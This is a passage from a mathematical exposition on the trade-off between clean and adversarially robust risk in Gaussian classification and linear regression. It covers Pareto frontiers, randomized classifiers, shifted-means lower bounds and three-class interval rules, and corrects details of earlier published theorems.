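All points with the same value of the weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −1/λ. Lowering the value slides this line down and to the left, and the best classifier lies where the line last touches the achievable region. A small λ makes the line steep, so it touches near the point with the lowest clean risk, while a large λ makes it nearly flat, so it touches near the lowest robust risk.

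For any λ above zero, a point found this way is on the frontier, because a classifier that was better on one risk and no worse on the other would have a lower sum. But this method can't always single out every point on the frontier. If part of the frontier bulges upwards, away from the origin, the line touches the two ends of the bulge but none of the points between them. If part of the frontier is straight, one weight makes the line lie along all of it, so every classifier there has the same sum. A weighted sum therefore singles out every point only when the frontier is strictly convex. A designer can reach the other points by setting a ceiling on robust risk and minimising clean risk among the classifiers that stay within it.

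### The frontier for two round Gaussian classes

In the two-Gaussian model, Lemma 4.2 of Dobriban and colleagues shows that it is enough to consider threshold rules. If positives are the minority and ε is below m, the frontier consists of the thresholds t from q/(2m), which minimizes clean risk, to q/(2(m − ε)), which minimizes robust risk at radius ε. As t increases over this range, clean risk rises and robust risk falls.

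To find the weight that selects a given t, set the derivative of the weighted sum to zero. With k = m − ε, the threshold equation gives

λ(t) = exp(−m²/2) sinh(mt − q/2) / [ exp(−k²/2) sinh(q/2 − kt) ].

The numerator of λ(t) is zero at the lower end of the range and grows with t, while the denominator shrinks and reaches zero at the upper end. So λ(t) rises steadily from zero to infinity, and each positive weight corresponds to one threshold strictly between the two ends. The frontier has slope −1/λ(t) at t, so it starts vertical and flattens as clean risk grows. Because it falls and flattens in this way, it is convex, and varying the weight in the weighted sum traces all of it.

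In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2, ε = 0.5), five weights give these points.

| Weight λ on robust risk | Threshold | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.1121 | 0.2084 |
| 0.25 | 0.801 | 0.1129 | 0.2010 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.1176 | 0.1923 |
| 4 | 1.204 | 0.1272 | 0.1872 |
| infinite | 1.386 | 0.1369 | 0.1862 |

In the middle row, robust risk falls by nearly three quarters of the possible reduction, while clean risk rises by less than a quarter of the possible increase. Each risk is flat near its own minimum, so the first reductions in robust risk add little clean risk, and the last ones add much more for the same gain.

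Averaging over more than two radii leads to points on the same curve. For example, drawing the radius uniformly from [0, 0.5] gives the same threshold as a weight of about 0.78.

The frontier shortens quickly as the radius falls. At radius 0.25 it runs from (0.112, 0.155) to (0.116, 0.151), so moving from one end to the other changes each risk by less than four errors per thousand examples.

### When the larger radius exceeds m

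Now take balanced classes with m = 1, and let the radius be 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let A(t) be the clean risk of threshold t. An attacker of radius 2 can shift every example by the full distance between the two centres, which turns each class into a copy of the other. Against a threshold rule this is the most harmful change, so the robust risk is 1 − A(t). The averaged risk is

(1 − p)A(t) + p(1 − A(t)) = p + (1 − 2p)A(t).

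The best rule minimizes A(t) when p is below 1/2 and maximizes it when p is above 1/2. The minimum is 0.159, at t = 0, and the maximum is 0.5, for a constant rule. The optimum therefore jumps from the midpoint to a constant rule as p passes 1/2. At p = 1/2, every threshold has an averaged risk of 0.5.

The frontier is the straight line from (0.159, 0.841) to (0.5, 0.5). No classifier, linear or not, lies below it, because shifting each class onto the other makes the robust risk at least 1 minus the clean risk. Points between the two ends are optimal only when p = 1/2, and then every point on the line is equally good. A designer who tries many weights will see only two classifiers and may wrongly conclude that no others are worth considering.

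Beyond radius 2 the frontier bulges upwards. At radius 2.5 the midpoint rule has a robust risk of 0.933, so the ends of the frontier, written as (clean risk, robust risk), are (0.159, 0.933) and (0.5, 0.5). The threshold 1.386 lies between them, with a clean risk of 0.329 and a robust risk of 0.772. No other deterministic classifier is at least as good on both risks and better on one, yet no weighted sum of the two risks is minimised at this threshold. The minimiser jumps from one end of the frontier to the other when the probability of the larger radius passes 0.44.

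These radii are unrealistically large, but they give a simple case in which changing the weights misses some of the options.

### What a coin flip adds

A classifier can also choose between two rules at random, tossing a fresh fair coin for each input. Suppose the attacker knows both rules but has to choose a change to the input before seeing the result of the toss. The classifier's clean risk is the average of the two rules' clean risks. Its robust risk is at most the average of their robust risks, since a change that fools one rule may not fool the other.

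The same perturbation fools both of two threshold rules, so choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives exactly the average of their clean risks and the average of their robust risks. At radius 2.5, a coin flip between the midpoint rule and a constant rule has clean risk 0.329 and robust risk 0.717. This robust risk is 0.055 lower than that of the threshold with the same clean risk. Biased coins give the other points on the straight line between the two rules, so randomizing replaces the bulge in the frontier with that line.

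It cannot do better than that with two classes. Let h(x) be the probability that a random classifier assigns +1 to x. For each number α between 0 and 1, let f_α be the deterministic rule that assigns +1 when h(x) is above α. On a negative example, the attacker's best change reaches the largest value of h within the radius, and this value equals the fraction of the rules f_α that err somewhere within that radius. The same holds for positive examples with the labels exchanged. Averaging over examples gives

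R(h, ε) = average of R(f_α, ε) over α, at every radius ε.

The risk pair of a random classifier is therefore an average of the risk pairs of deterministic classifiers. Where the frontier is convex, randomizing does not improve on deterministic classifiers. In the running example, choosing between the two end rules with a fair coin gives the risk pair (0.124, 0.197), while the single threshold 0.984 gives (0.118, 0.192).

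The identity also implies that at any one radius some f_α is at least as good as h. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two classes. The result seems to conflict with *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), which argued that a random mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the 2020 theorem concerns a regularised attacker, whereas theirs has a fixed radius.

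*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) illustrates the appeal of mixtures with a single example and two classifiers. An attacker can always cause an error on the example under either classifier, but only half the time under a coin flip between them. If the example is positive, the deterministic rule "assign +1 if either classifier does" protects it completely. This rule may do worse on negative examples, but by the identity, either it or the rule "assign +1 only if both do" matches the coin flip overall. Randomness can still help when the designer is restricted to a set of rules such as half-spaces, because combining two half-spaces does not generally give another half-space.

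These results assume that the coin stays secret and that the attacker has one attempt. An attacker who sees the coin first can tailor the change to the chosen rule, which raises the robust risk to the average of the two rules' separate risks. For threshold rules, the robust risk already equals that average, so seeing the coin makes no difference. Repeated attempts increase the risk more. If each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and there is a new coin flip each time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time.

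When a coin flip chooses between the midpoint rule and "always −1" on each attempt, an attacker with unlimited attempts doesn't need to alter the positive examples, because the coin will eventually select "always −1", which misclassifies them. At radius 2.5, the attacker defeats all positives and 93% of negatives, a risk of 0.967. Tossing the coin once and keeping the result prevents this, but the deployed system is then one of the two original rules. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) cites evidence that existing methods for building random ensembles are more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

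*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that with three classes, randomizing the classifier can lower the best robust risk even at a single radius. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε can bring any two to a common point, but not all three. Whichever label a deterministic classifier gives that point, it misclassifies at least one of the two inputs. At most one of the three inputs is therefore safe, and the robust risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two inputs can meet has a robust risk of only 1/2.

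### Frontiers in linear regression

Regression predicts a number instead of a label, and squared error replaces the error rate. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive the whole frontier for a simple case. The inputs are standard normal, the outcome is y = θ₀·x plus normal noise with variance σ², and the predictor is θ·x. The attacker may move x by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which adds ε‖θ‖ to the absolute error of every prediction. Apart from a constant factor, the clean risk is

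S = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

and the robust risk is

S + 2√(2/π) ε‖θ‖√S + ε²‖θ‖².

For any fixed change to an input, squared error is a convex function of θ, and taking the worst change preserves convexity, so clean and robust risk are both convex in θ. Averaging the weights of two predictors therefore gives a predictor whose clean risk is no higher than the average of their clean risks, and the same holds for robust risk. This makes the frontier convex, and minimising weighted sums of the two risks finds every point on it.

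The solutions all have the form θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ grows with the weight on robust risk, so the best predictors keep the direction of the true weights θ₀ but shrink their size. With ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, which after rescaling matches the case Javanmard and colleagues plot, the true weights have a clean risk of 1 and a robust risk of 2.05. Multiplying them by about 0.52 gives the lowest robust risk, 1.76, and raises the clean risk to 1.23.

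This trade-off is present at every positive radius if θ₀ is not zero. A slight shrinkage of θ₀ lowers robust risk in proportion to the shrinkage but raises clean risk only in proportion to the square of the shrinkage. Rescaling a classifier's weights and threshold together has no such effect, because it leaves every label unchanged. Symmetric data can therefore remove the trade-off in classification but not in regression.

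Javanmard and colleagues also ask whether training on finite data reaches the frontier. They fix the test radius at ε and vary the radius used in adversarial training, which fits the predictor to training inputs changed in the worst permitted way. As the number of examples per weight grows, the resulting curve approaches the frontier, and each point on the frontier corresponds to some training radius. They find that moderate adversarial training also lowers clean risk when there are fewer examples than weights. A researcher with little data might therefore see both risks fall, although a trade-off remains with unlimited data.

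Mehrabi and colleagues carry out a similar analysis for an attacker who shifts the whole distribution, with a limit of ε on the root-mean-square size of the changes. This attacker makes larger changes to examples with larger errors, and the robust risk becomes

(√S + ε‖θ‖)².

In the numerical case above, it is 2.25 at the true weights instead of 2.05. The lowest achievable value is 1.87, with the weights multiplied by 0.42. For inputs with a general covariance matrix Σ, the frontier consists of the ridge regression predictors (Σ + γI)⁻¹E[yx] until the attack is so strong that predicting zero is best, which happens at a budget of 0.71 in the numerical case.

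Mehrabi and colleagues' plots show a longer frontier for larger budgets. As correlation between the inputs increases, the end with the lowest clean risk stays in place, while the other end first moves towards higher values of both risks and then moves back. They also fit two-layer networks with random first-layer weights to a quadratic function of ten inputs, using an approximation for small budgets. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 hidden units lowered both risks but did not shorten the frontier.

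### Directions of the weights in Gaussian classification

For two round Gaussian classes and rules without an adjustable threshold, the frontier of Mehrabi and colleagues is a curve under ℓ∞ changes but a single point under ℓ2 changes, because both ℓ2 risks depend only on the angle between the weights and μ and are lowest when that angle is zero.

Their argument that weighted sums find the whole frontier has a gap, because it treats the zero-one loss as a convex function of the model's weights. That loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not convex. Each point they compute from a positive weight in the sum is still on the frontier, but weighted sums may miss other points.

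For an attacker with a fixed radius, a different argument proves that the frontier is convex where robust risk is below one half. With identity covariance and weights w scaled to ℓ2 length 1, the clean risk is Φ(−w·μ) and the ℓ∞ robust risk is Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)). The clean margin w·μ and the robust margin w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ are both positive in this range. Averaging the weights of two rules gives margins at least as large as the averages of their margins, and scaling the result back to length 1 cannot reduce them. Since Φ(−z) is decreasing, and convex for positive z, the new rule's clean and robust risks are no higher than the averages of the original rules' clean and robust risks.

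### Class proportions and unequal features

In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) measure how much clean accuracy the most robust classifier loses. They study two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix under ℓ∞ attacks.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues first examine class imbalance. Without an attacker, unequal classes make classification easier, because guessing the larger class is right more often. They prove that the clean risk of the most robust rule can instead rise as the classes move away from balance, then fall. If the covariance is the identity and μ has only one nonzero coordinate, their condition for this rise reduces to ε > m/2. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 problems then have the same best thresholds, so the threshold formula gives the clean risks below for m = 1.

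| Proportion of positives | Lowest possible clean risk | Clean risk of the best rule at radius 0.5 | Clean risk of the best rule at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 40% | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.191 |
| 30% | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.229 |
| 20% | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.192 |
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

At radius 0.75, a modest class imbalance of 30 to 70 raises the clean risk of the most robust rule by nearly half. The threshold shifts so far towards the smaller class that the rule misses about three quarters of the positives. With greater imbalance, the rule predicts negative for almost every input, and its clean risk is close to the proportion of positives.

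Even with balanced classes, there can be a trade-off when the features differ in strength. An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce every coordinate of μ by ε, which weakens small coordinates proportionally more than large ones. With identity covariance and ε = 0.2, μ = (0.7, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction, so one rule minimizes both risks. But μ = (1, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.2), which points in a different direction, so different rules minimize the two risks.

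For a general covariance, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the exact condition for a rule to minimise both risks in the balanced case. For some number c ≥ ε, every feature that the Bayes classifier uses must have a mean of size c with the same sign as its weight, and every other feature must have a mean no larger than c. They consider this much symmetry implausible in real data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a related trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to shifts in the data, in which the relative strength of features also matters.

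When the condition fails, the most robust rule loses some clean accuracy. For balanced classes and small radii, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that its extra clean risk is at most a constant times ε². They also prove a lower bound of the same order when the features are independent and every mean is at least ε in absolute value. The extra risk scales with ε² because the best weights turn by an angle roughly proportional to ε, and clean risk near its minimum grows roughly with the square of that angle. For μ = (1, 0.4), the most robust rule has an extra clean risk of 0.0022 at ε = 0.2 and 0.0004 at ε = 0.1.

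They conclude that robust classifiers with nearly optimal clean accuracy should be possible in principle. How small the radius must be depends on the number of features p, however. With identity covariance and no zero coordinates in μ, the constant in their bounds is proportional to

C = p − ‖μ‖₁² / ‖μ‖₂².

C is zero when all coordinates of μ have the same size, and approaches p − 1 as one coordinate comes to dominate. The simple upper bound requires ε√C to be at most half of ‖μ‖₂. With thousands of unequal features, a change that is tiny in every coordinate may still be too large for the bound to apply.

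## When linear classifiers stop being enough

The isoperimetric proof covers two spherical Gaussian classes under ℓ2 attacks. A different argument covers any shared covariance matrix and any norm, and shows that the best classifier at a single radius is still linear. But the direction of its weights may change with the radius, and then the best classifier for an average over radii can have a curved boundary. A third class creates further problems for linear classifiers, some of them even at a single radius.

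### The shifted-means bound

Let the positive class have distribution N(μ, Σ) and the negative class N(−μ, Σ), with a proportion π of positives as before. For any vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, an attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add z to every negative one. This attack does not depend on the classifier, so it may not be the worst one, but R(f, ε) is at least the error rate it causes.

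After the shift, the classes have distributions N(μ − z, Σ) and N(−(μ − z), Σ). The classifier f therefore faces an ordinary problem with no attacker and with different means, and it cannot do better there than the Bayes classifier. The difficulty of that problem depends on π and on one number, the separation

k = √( (μ − z)·Σ⁻¹(μ − z) ),

which is the distance from each shifted mean to the midpoint in units of the data's own spread. Writing q = ln((1 − π)/π) as before, we get

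R(f, ε) ≥ π Φ(q/(2k) − k) + (1 − π) Φ(−q/(2k) − k).

For balanced classes, the right-hand side is Φ(−k). The bound rises as k falls, so the permitted shift z that brings the means closest together in this metric gives the strongest bound. When ε ≥ ‖μ‖, the shift z = μ moves both classes to the same place, and no classifier beats the better constant rule.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived this bound for balanced classes. They start from pairs of examples, one from each class, that the attacker can move to a common point. Any classifier gets at most one member of such a pair right, so the minimum possible error rate rises with the share of the data that the attacker can pair up. For Gaussian classes, the best way to form pairs is to shift each class by a constant and pair the examples that then coincide.

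### A linear rule attains the bound

Let z be the best shift, with ε < ‖μ‖, and set w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Take any other permitted shift z′. Every point on the segment from z to z′ is also permitted, and moving along it cannot reduce the separation, because z already makes it as small as possible. The derivative of k² at the start of the segment is −2w·(z′ − z), so this number must be at least zero. Hence

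w·z′ ≤ w·z for every permitted z′.

So z has the largest weighted sum of any permitted change, with w·z = ε‖w‖\*. The worst attack on the rule "assign +1 when w·x ≥ c" lowers w·x as much as possible on positive examples and raises it as much as possible on negative ones. Subtracting z from every positive example and adding it to every negative one achieves this, so the rule's robust risk equals its clean risk on the shifted problem.

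The threshold c comes from the Bayes classifier for the shifted problem, which assigns +1 when (μ − z)·Σ⁻¹x ≥ q/2. This is the linear rule with weights w and c = q/2. Its robust risk equals the lower bound, so no classifier, linear or not, has lower robust risk at radius ε.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) states the result in this form, again for balanced classes, but the steps above don't use π = 1/2, so it also holds for unequal classes. For round classes and ℓ2 attacks, the best shift is εμ/m and the separation is m − ε, so we recover Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues without using isoperimetry.

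### How the direction depends on the radius

Under ℓ∞ attacks with Σ = I, each coordinate of z can be chosen separately. If |μᵢ| is at most ε, the best choice is zᵢ = μᵢ, which cancels the coordinate. Otherwise zᵢ has size ε and the sign of μᵢ. The weights μ − z are therefore the means, each moved towards zero by up to ε without crossing it. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding and write it η_ε(μ). The best rule assigns +1 when η_ε(μ)·x ≥ q/2.

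Dobriban and colleagues derive the same rule in their Theorem 6.3 with a different proof. They fix ‖w‖₂ = 1, note that an ℓ∞ attacker reduces the margin w·μ to w·μ − ε‖w‖₁, and maximise the reduced margin. This shows only that the rule is optimal among linear classifiers. They prove optimality among all classifiers only when μ has a single nonzero coordinate, whereas the shifted-means bound establishes it for every μ.

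For balanced classes with μ = (2, 1), soft-thresholding gives the following rules.

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Best weights | Ratio of weights | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 to 1 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | (1.75, 0.75) | 2.3 to 1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 to 1 | 0.057 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | first feature only | 0.159 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | first feature only | 0.309 |

The weaker feature has less influence on the best rule as the radius grows, and none from radius 1 onwards. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this dependence on the radius is enough to create a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

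Two classification problems with the same clean error rate can have very different robust error rates. Dan and colleagues compare two means of ℓ2 length 6 in p dimensions. Every coordinate of the first is 6/√p, while the second has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to 6. With p = 10,000 and Σ = I, the Bayes classifier misclassifies about one clean example in a billion in either case. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.06 can cancel the first mean, which raises the error rate to one half. With the second mean, the same attacker only reduces the separation from 6 to 5.94, so the error rate stays below two in a billion.

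When μ and Σ are unknown, Dan and colleagues estimate them from n examples, find the best shift for the estimates and form the weights as before. They prove that the resulting robust risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the order of r·exp(−r²/8)·p/n, where r is twice the separation after the shift. An earlier method by Schmidt and colleagues uses the estimated mean as the weights. As n grows, these weights approach μ, which is the best direction for clean risk when Σ = I. In the example with μ = (2, 1) and radius 0.5, the weights (2, 1) have a robust risk of 0.059 against the optimal 0.057, and more data would not close that gap.

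### When one direction serves every radius

The weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) keep the direction of the clean weights Σ⁻¹μ only if z is a multiple of μ. A best shift always uses the whole radius when ε < ‖μ‖, so it would have to be z = εμ/‖μ‖. By the condition above, this z is best exactly when it has the largest weighted sum under the weights Σ⁻¹μ, that is, when

μ·Σ⁻¹μ = ‖μ‖ ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖\*.

The left side never exceeds the right side, by the definition of the dual norm. The condition does not involve ε, so either one direction is best at every radius below ‖μ‖, or the best direction differs from the clean one at every positive radius below ‖μ‖.

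When the condition holds, linear rules also suffice for averages over radii below ‖μ‖. To prove this, let the attacker use the shift εμ/‖μ‖ at each radius ε. Averaged over Q, the positive examples then come from a mixture of normal distributions with means aμ, where a = 1 − ε/‖μ‖, and the negative examples from the mirror image of that mixture. The averaged risk of any f is at least its error rate on these two mixtures, and so at least the Bayes risk for them. With M² = μ·Σ⁻¹μ and v = Σ⁻¹μ, the Bayes classifier assigns +1 when

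π E[ exp(−a²M²/2) exp(a v·x) ] ≥ (1 − π) E[ exp(−a²M²/2) exp(−a v·x) ].

Every a is positive, so the left side increases with v·x and the right side decreases, which makes the Bayes classifier for the mixtures a threshold on v·x. The shift εμ/‖μ‖ is the worst attack on this linear classifier at every radius, so its averaged robust risk equals the lower bound. The threshold solves the equation derived earlier for round classes, with k = M(1 − ε/‖μ‖).

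(For round classes and ℓ2 attacks, this gives a second proof that linear rules suffice. It is less general in one respect, since the isoperimetric proof also covers radii above m, where a turns negative and the monotonicity fails.)

What the condition demands depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ2 attacks, Σ⁻¹μ must point along μ, so μ must be an eigenvector of Σ. In other words, the line through the two centres must be one of the principal axes of the classes.
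- Under ℓ∞ attacks with Σ = I, all nonzero entries of μ must have the same size. For a general Σ, the condition matches the one that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found for a single rule to minimise both clean and robust risk in balanced classes.
- If the size of a change δ is √(δ·Σ⁻¹δ), the condition holds for every μ.

The last case fits Bhagoji and colleagues' explanation of why some features help only when there is no attacker. They attribute this to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the norm that describes the spread of the data. When the two norms agree, a single direction is best at every perturbation size.

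### A correction to the theorem on general covariance

In Appendix A.3, Dobriban and colleagues give their own extension to a general covariance matrix under ℓ2 attacks. They assume that μ is an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue λ of Σ, and state that the best rule assigns +1 when

(1 − ε/‖μ‖) μ·x ≥ √λ q/2.

The derivation above differs in two places. The vector μ can be any eigenvector of Σ, and the threshold should contain λ instead of √λ. The λ appears when we substitute Σ⁻¹μ = μ/λ into the rule (μ − z)·Σ⁻¹x ≥ q/2 and multiply by λ.

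A one-dimensional case with no attacker confirms that the factor is λ rather than √λ. Let the centres be 2 and −2, the variance 4 and the proportion of positives 0.2. This is the running example in units half as large, so its threshold of 0.693 should become 1.386. Using λ gives this value, while using √λ gives 0.693 and raises the clean risk from 0.112 to 0.123. The two versions agree when λ = 1 or when the classes are balanced.

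The restriction to the smallest eigenvalue seems to come from an inverted matrix in the proof. Dobriban and colleagues rescale the data so that each class varies equally in every direction, which turns the attacker's ball of perturbations into an ellipsoid. Rescaling shrinks the directions in which the data vary most, so the ellipsoid is shortest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and half-spaces whose normal points along that eigenvector grow least. The isoperimetric argument therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue, and the shifted-means bound handles the others. Their later journal version has the same eigenvalue condition and factor.

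### An average with a curved optimum

When the best direction changes with the radius, a linear classifier may not be enough to minimize the robust risk averaged over radii. For example, suppose the classes are balanced, Σ = I, μ = (2, 1), and the ℓ∞ attack radius is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The best weights are (2, 1) at radius 0 and (1.5, 0.5) at radius 0.5.

Call a rule increasing if raising either input never changes its output from +1 to −1. Against an increasing rule, the most harmful change to a positive example lowers both inputs by ε, and the most harmful change to a negative example raises both by ε. The worst attack is thus exactly a shift by (ε, ε). For other rules this shift may not be the worst attack, but it is always permitted. So every classifier has an averaged risk at least as high as its error rate in telling apart two mixtures:

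- positive examples from N((2, 1), I) or N((1.5, 0.5), I), with equal probability
- negative examples from N((−2, −1), I) or N((−1.5, −0.5), I), with equal probability.

The Bayes classifier for these mixtures compares their densities. After we cancel the common factor exp(−‖x‖₂²/2), the boundary is where

e^(−2.5) sinh(2x₁ + x₂) + e^(−1.25) sinh(1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 0.

The exponents 2.5 and 1.25 are half the squared lengths of the two means. The left side increases with both inputs, so the Bayes classifier is increasing. The shift is therefore the worst attack on this classifier. The classifier's averaged robust risk then equals the lower bound, so it is optimal among all classifiers.

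The optimal boundary is curved. Near the origin, sinh u ≈ u, and x₁ falls by 0.379 for each unit increase in x₂. Far from the origin, the exponentials dominate, and x₁ falls by 3/7, or about 0.429, per unit. Every linear rule therefore disagrees with the optimal rule on a region of positive probability. Because the two mixture densities differ off the boundary, this disagreement gives every linear rule a strictly higher error rate than the optimal rule.

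The difference is very small in this example. By symmetry, the best linear rule has threshold zero, and its weights have a ratio of 2.63 to 1. The table compares the two boundaries.

| x₂ | x₁ on the optimal boundary | x₁ on the best straight boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.380 | −0.380 |
| 2 | −0.761 | −0.760 |
| 4 | −1.535 | −1.521 |
| 8 | −3.141 | −3.041 |

The boundaries differ visibly only where data are very rare. At x₂ = 4, the optimal boundary is at least about 4.5 standard deviations from all four component means. The linear and optimal rules both have an averaged risk of 0.0351, and the linear rule makes only about two more errors per hundred million examples.

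### Many weak features

The loss can be larger when an attack removes most of the information. Suppose we have one strong feature x₁ with mean 1 and 900 weak features with mean 0.1 each, all with variance 1 and independent given the label. The classes are balanced, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. Let T be the sum of the weak features divided by 30, which also has variance 1. Without an attack, T has mean 3 for positive examples and −3 for negative ones. An attack of radius 0.1 can cancel the mean of every weak feature, so that T carries no information, but x₁ still has a mean of 0.9.

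The previous argument applies with a shift of 0.1 in every feature, and the optimal boundary is

e^(−5) sinh(x₁ + 3T) + e^(−0.405) sinh(0.9x₁) = 0.

The left side again increases with every feature, so this rule is optimal among all classifiers. The best linear rule gives T a weight of about 0.43 relative to x₁. The next table shows how large T must be for each rule to predict +1 when the strong feature favors −1.

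| Strong feature x₁ | T needed, optimal rule | T needed, best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| −0.5 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| −1 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| −2 | 2.79 | 4.62 |

A value of T near 3 or −3 is unlikely after an attack, so a large |T| is evidence that there was no attack and that the weak features can be trusted. An attack would produce a small |T|, so when |T| is small it is better to rely on the strong feature. A linear rule has to give T the same weight in both cases.

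Numerical integration gives the optimal rule a clean risk of 0.016 and a robust risk of 0.195, for an average of 0.106. The best linear rule is worse at both radii, with a clean risk of 0.017 and a robust risk of 0.204. Its average is 0.111, or about five more errors per thousand examples. For either radius alone, some linear rule would be optimal.

### Three classes on a line

With three classes, difficulties appear even without averaging over perturbation sizes. Dobriban and colleagues study Gaussian classes −1, 0 and +1 whose centres lie on a line, with identity covariance and ℓ2 attacks. The natural counterpart of a threshold rule is an interval rule, which assigns −1 up to a lower threshold, +1 from an upper threshold upwards, and 0 in between.

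To keep the formulas short, put the centres at −m, 0 and m, and let the two outer classes be equally common, with the middle class α times as common as each of them. Theorem 5.1, which also covers uneven spacing and unequal outer classes, gives the best interval rule for ε < m/2. There are two candidates:

- The rule can drop the middle class and split the line at 0.
- It can keep the middle class, with thresholds at ±h, where h = m/2 + ln α / (m − 2ε).

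The second formula is the two-class threshold applied twice, once between the middle class and each neighbour. The centres of neighbouring classes are only m apart, so the attacker needs a radius of just m/2 to bring them together, instead of the m needed for the outer pair. (Once ε reaches m/2, some two-class rule does at least as well as any interval rule.)

No point in a middle interval narrower than 2ε is classified robustly at radius ε, so the best width is either zero or more than 2ε. It jumps from one to the other at a critical value of α. For m = 1 and ε = 0.3, this value is about 1.42, where the middle class makes up 41.5% of the data. The best rule has no middle region just below this value, but just above it the region is 2.7 wide and extends well past both outer centres.

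At the critical value, both rules have a robust risk of 0.556, but they distribute the errors differently. Under attack, the rule that drops the middle class misses all of that class and 24% of each outer class, while the rule that keeps it misses 28% of the middle class and 75% of each outer class. A small change in the estimated class proportions could therefore greatly change which examples the classifier classifies correctly under attack.

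Without an attacker, the middle region widens continuously from zero, with no jump. For m = 1, it appears when α passes e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, or 23% of the data.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the weights can jump as well. Dobriban and colleagues show in Theorem 6.4 that, for class centres −μ, 0 and μ, the best interval rule has weights η_ε(μ) if it drops the middle class and η_2ε(μ) if it keeps it. With μ = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the weights are (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4, 0), respectively. The second feature helps separate the outer classes from each other, but an attacker with this perturbation radius can cancel its contribution to separating neighbouring classes.

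### Whether interval rules are best

Theorem 5.1 compares interval rules only with each other. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the best interval rule is also the best of all classifiers (Conjecture 5.2). They had no proof, and they explain why neither of the two-class arguments extends to the conjecture.

The isoperimetric argument replaces any two-class classifier by a threshold rule that is at least as good on each class. Example 5.6 shows that this replacement can fail with three classes. The centres are −1, 0 and 1, the radius is 0.3, and the classifier assigns −1 below 1, +1 from 1 to 2.15, 0 from 2.15 to 4, and +1 above 4. Under attack it misclassifies 4.5% of the negative class, 99.3% of the middle class and 81.5% of the positive class. An interval rule needs a lower threshold of at least 1.00 to do as well on the negative class, and an upper threshold of at most 1.60 to do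 as well on the positive class. These thresholds are less than 0.6 (twice the radius) apart, so an attacker can make the rule misclassify the entire middle class. No interval rule therefore matches the example on all three classes.

The example does not refute the conjecture. Half of its data belong to the middle class, so the odd classifier has a robust risk of 0.711. The best interval rule has a robust risk of 0.495, only slightly better than the 0.5 from assigning 0 to everything. A proof of the conjecture would have to allow losses on one class in exchange for gains on another.

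The replacement does work for every classifier that either never outputs 0 or keeps its regions for −1 and +1 more than 2ε apart (Theorem 5.4). In the second case, no middle-class example is within ε of both regions, so the probability that an attack succeeds is the sum of the probabilities for the two regions. Replacing each region by a half-space cannot raise either term. The theorem covers many nonlinear classifiers, but not those that output 0 somewhere and have their regions for −1 and +1 close together somewhere else, as in Example 5.6.

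The shifted-means argument gives a result for all classifiers if the middle class is rare enough. In the proof of Theorem 5.7, the attacker moves both outer classes inwards by ε and leaves the middle class unchanged. If the Bayes classifier for the shifted problem never outputs 0, its clean risk there equals its robust risk in the original problem, so it is optimal. In the symmetric case this requires α ≤ exp(−(m − ε)²/2). For m = 1 and ε = 0.3, the middle class can make up at most 28% of the data. Between 28% and 41.5%, the best interval rule still never outputs 0, but this proof no longer shows that it is optimal among all classifiers.

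The argument fails when the middle class is more common, because an attacker pushes some middle-class examples left and others right, and no single shift can do both. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common classes, m = 1 and ε = 0.3. Under any permitted shifts of the three means, the Bayes risk is at most about 0.491. They report a robust risk of 0.56 for the best interval rule, but this is the risk of the best rule that keeps the middle class. By their own theorem, the best interval rule drops that class and has a risk of 0.495. The corrected gap is much smaller, but the shifted-means argument still cannot close it.

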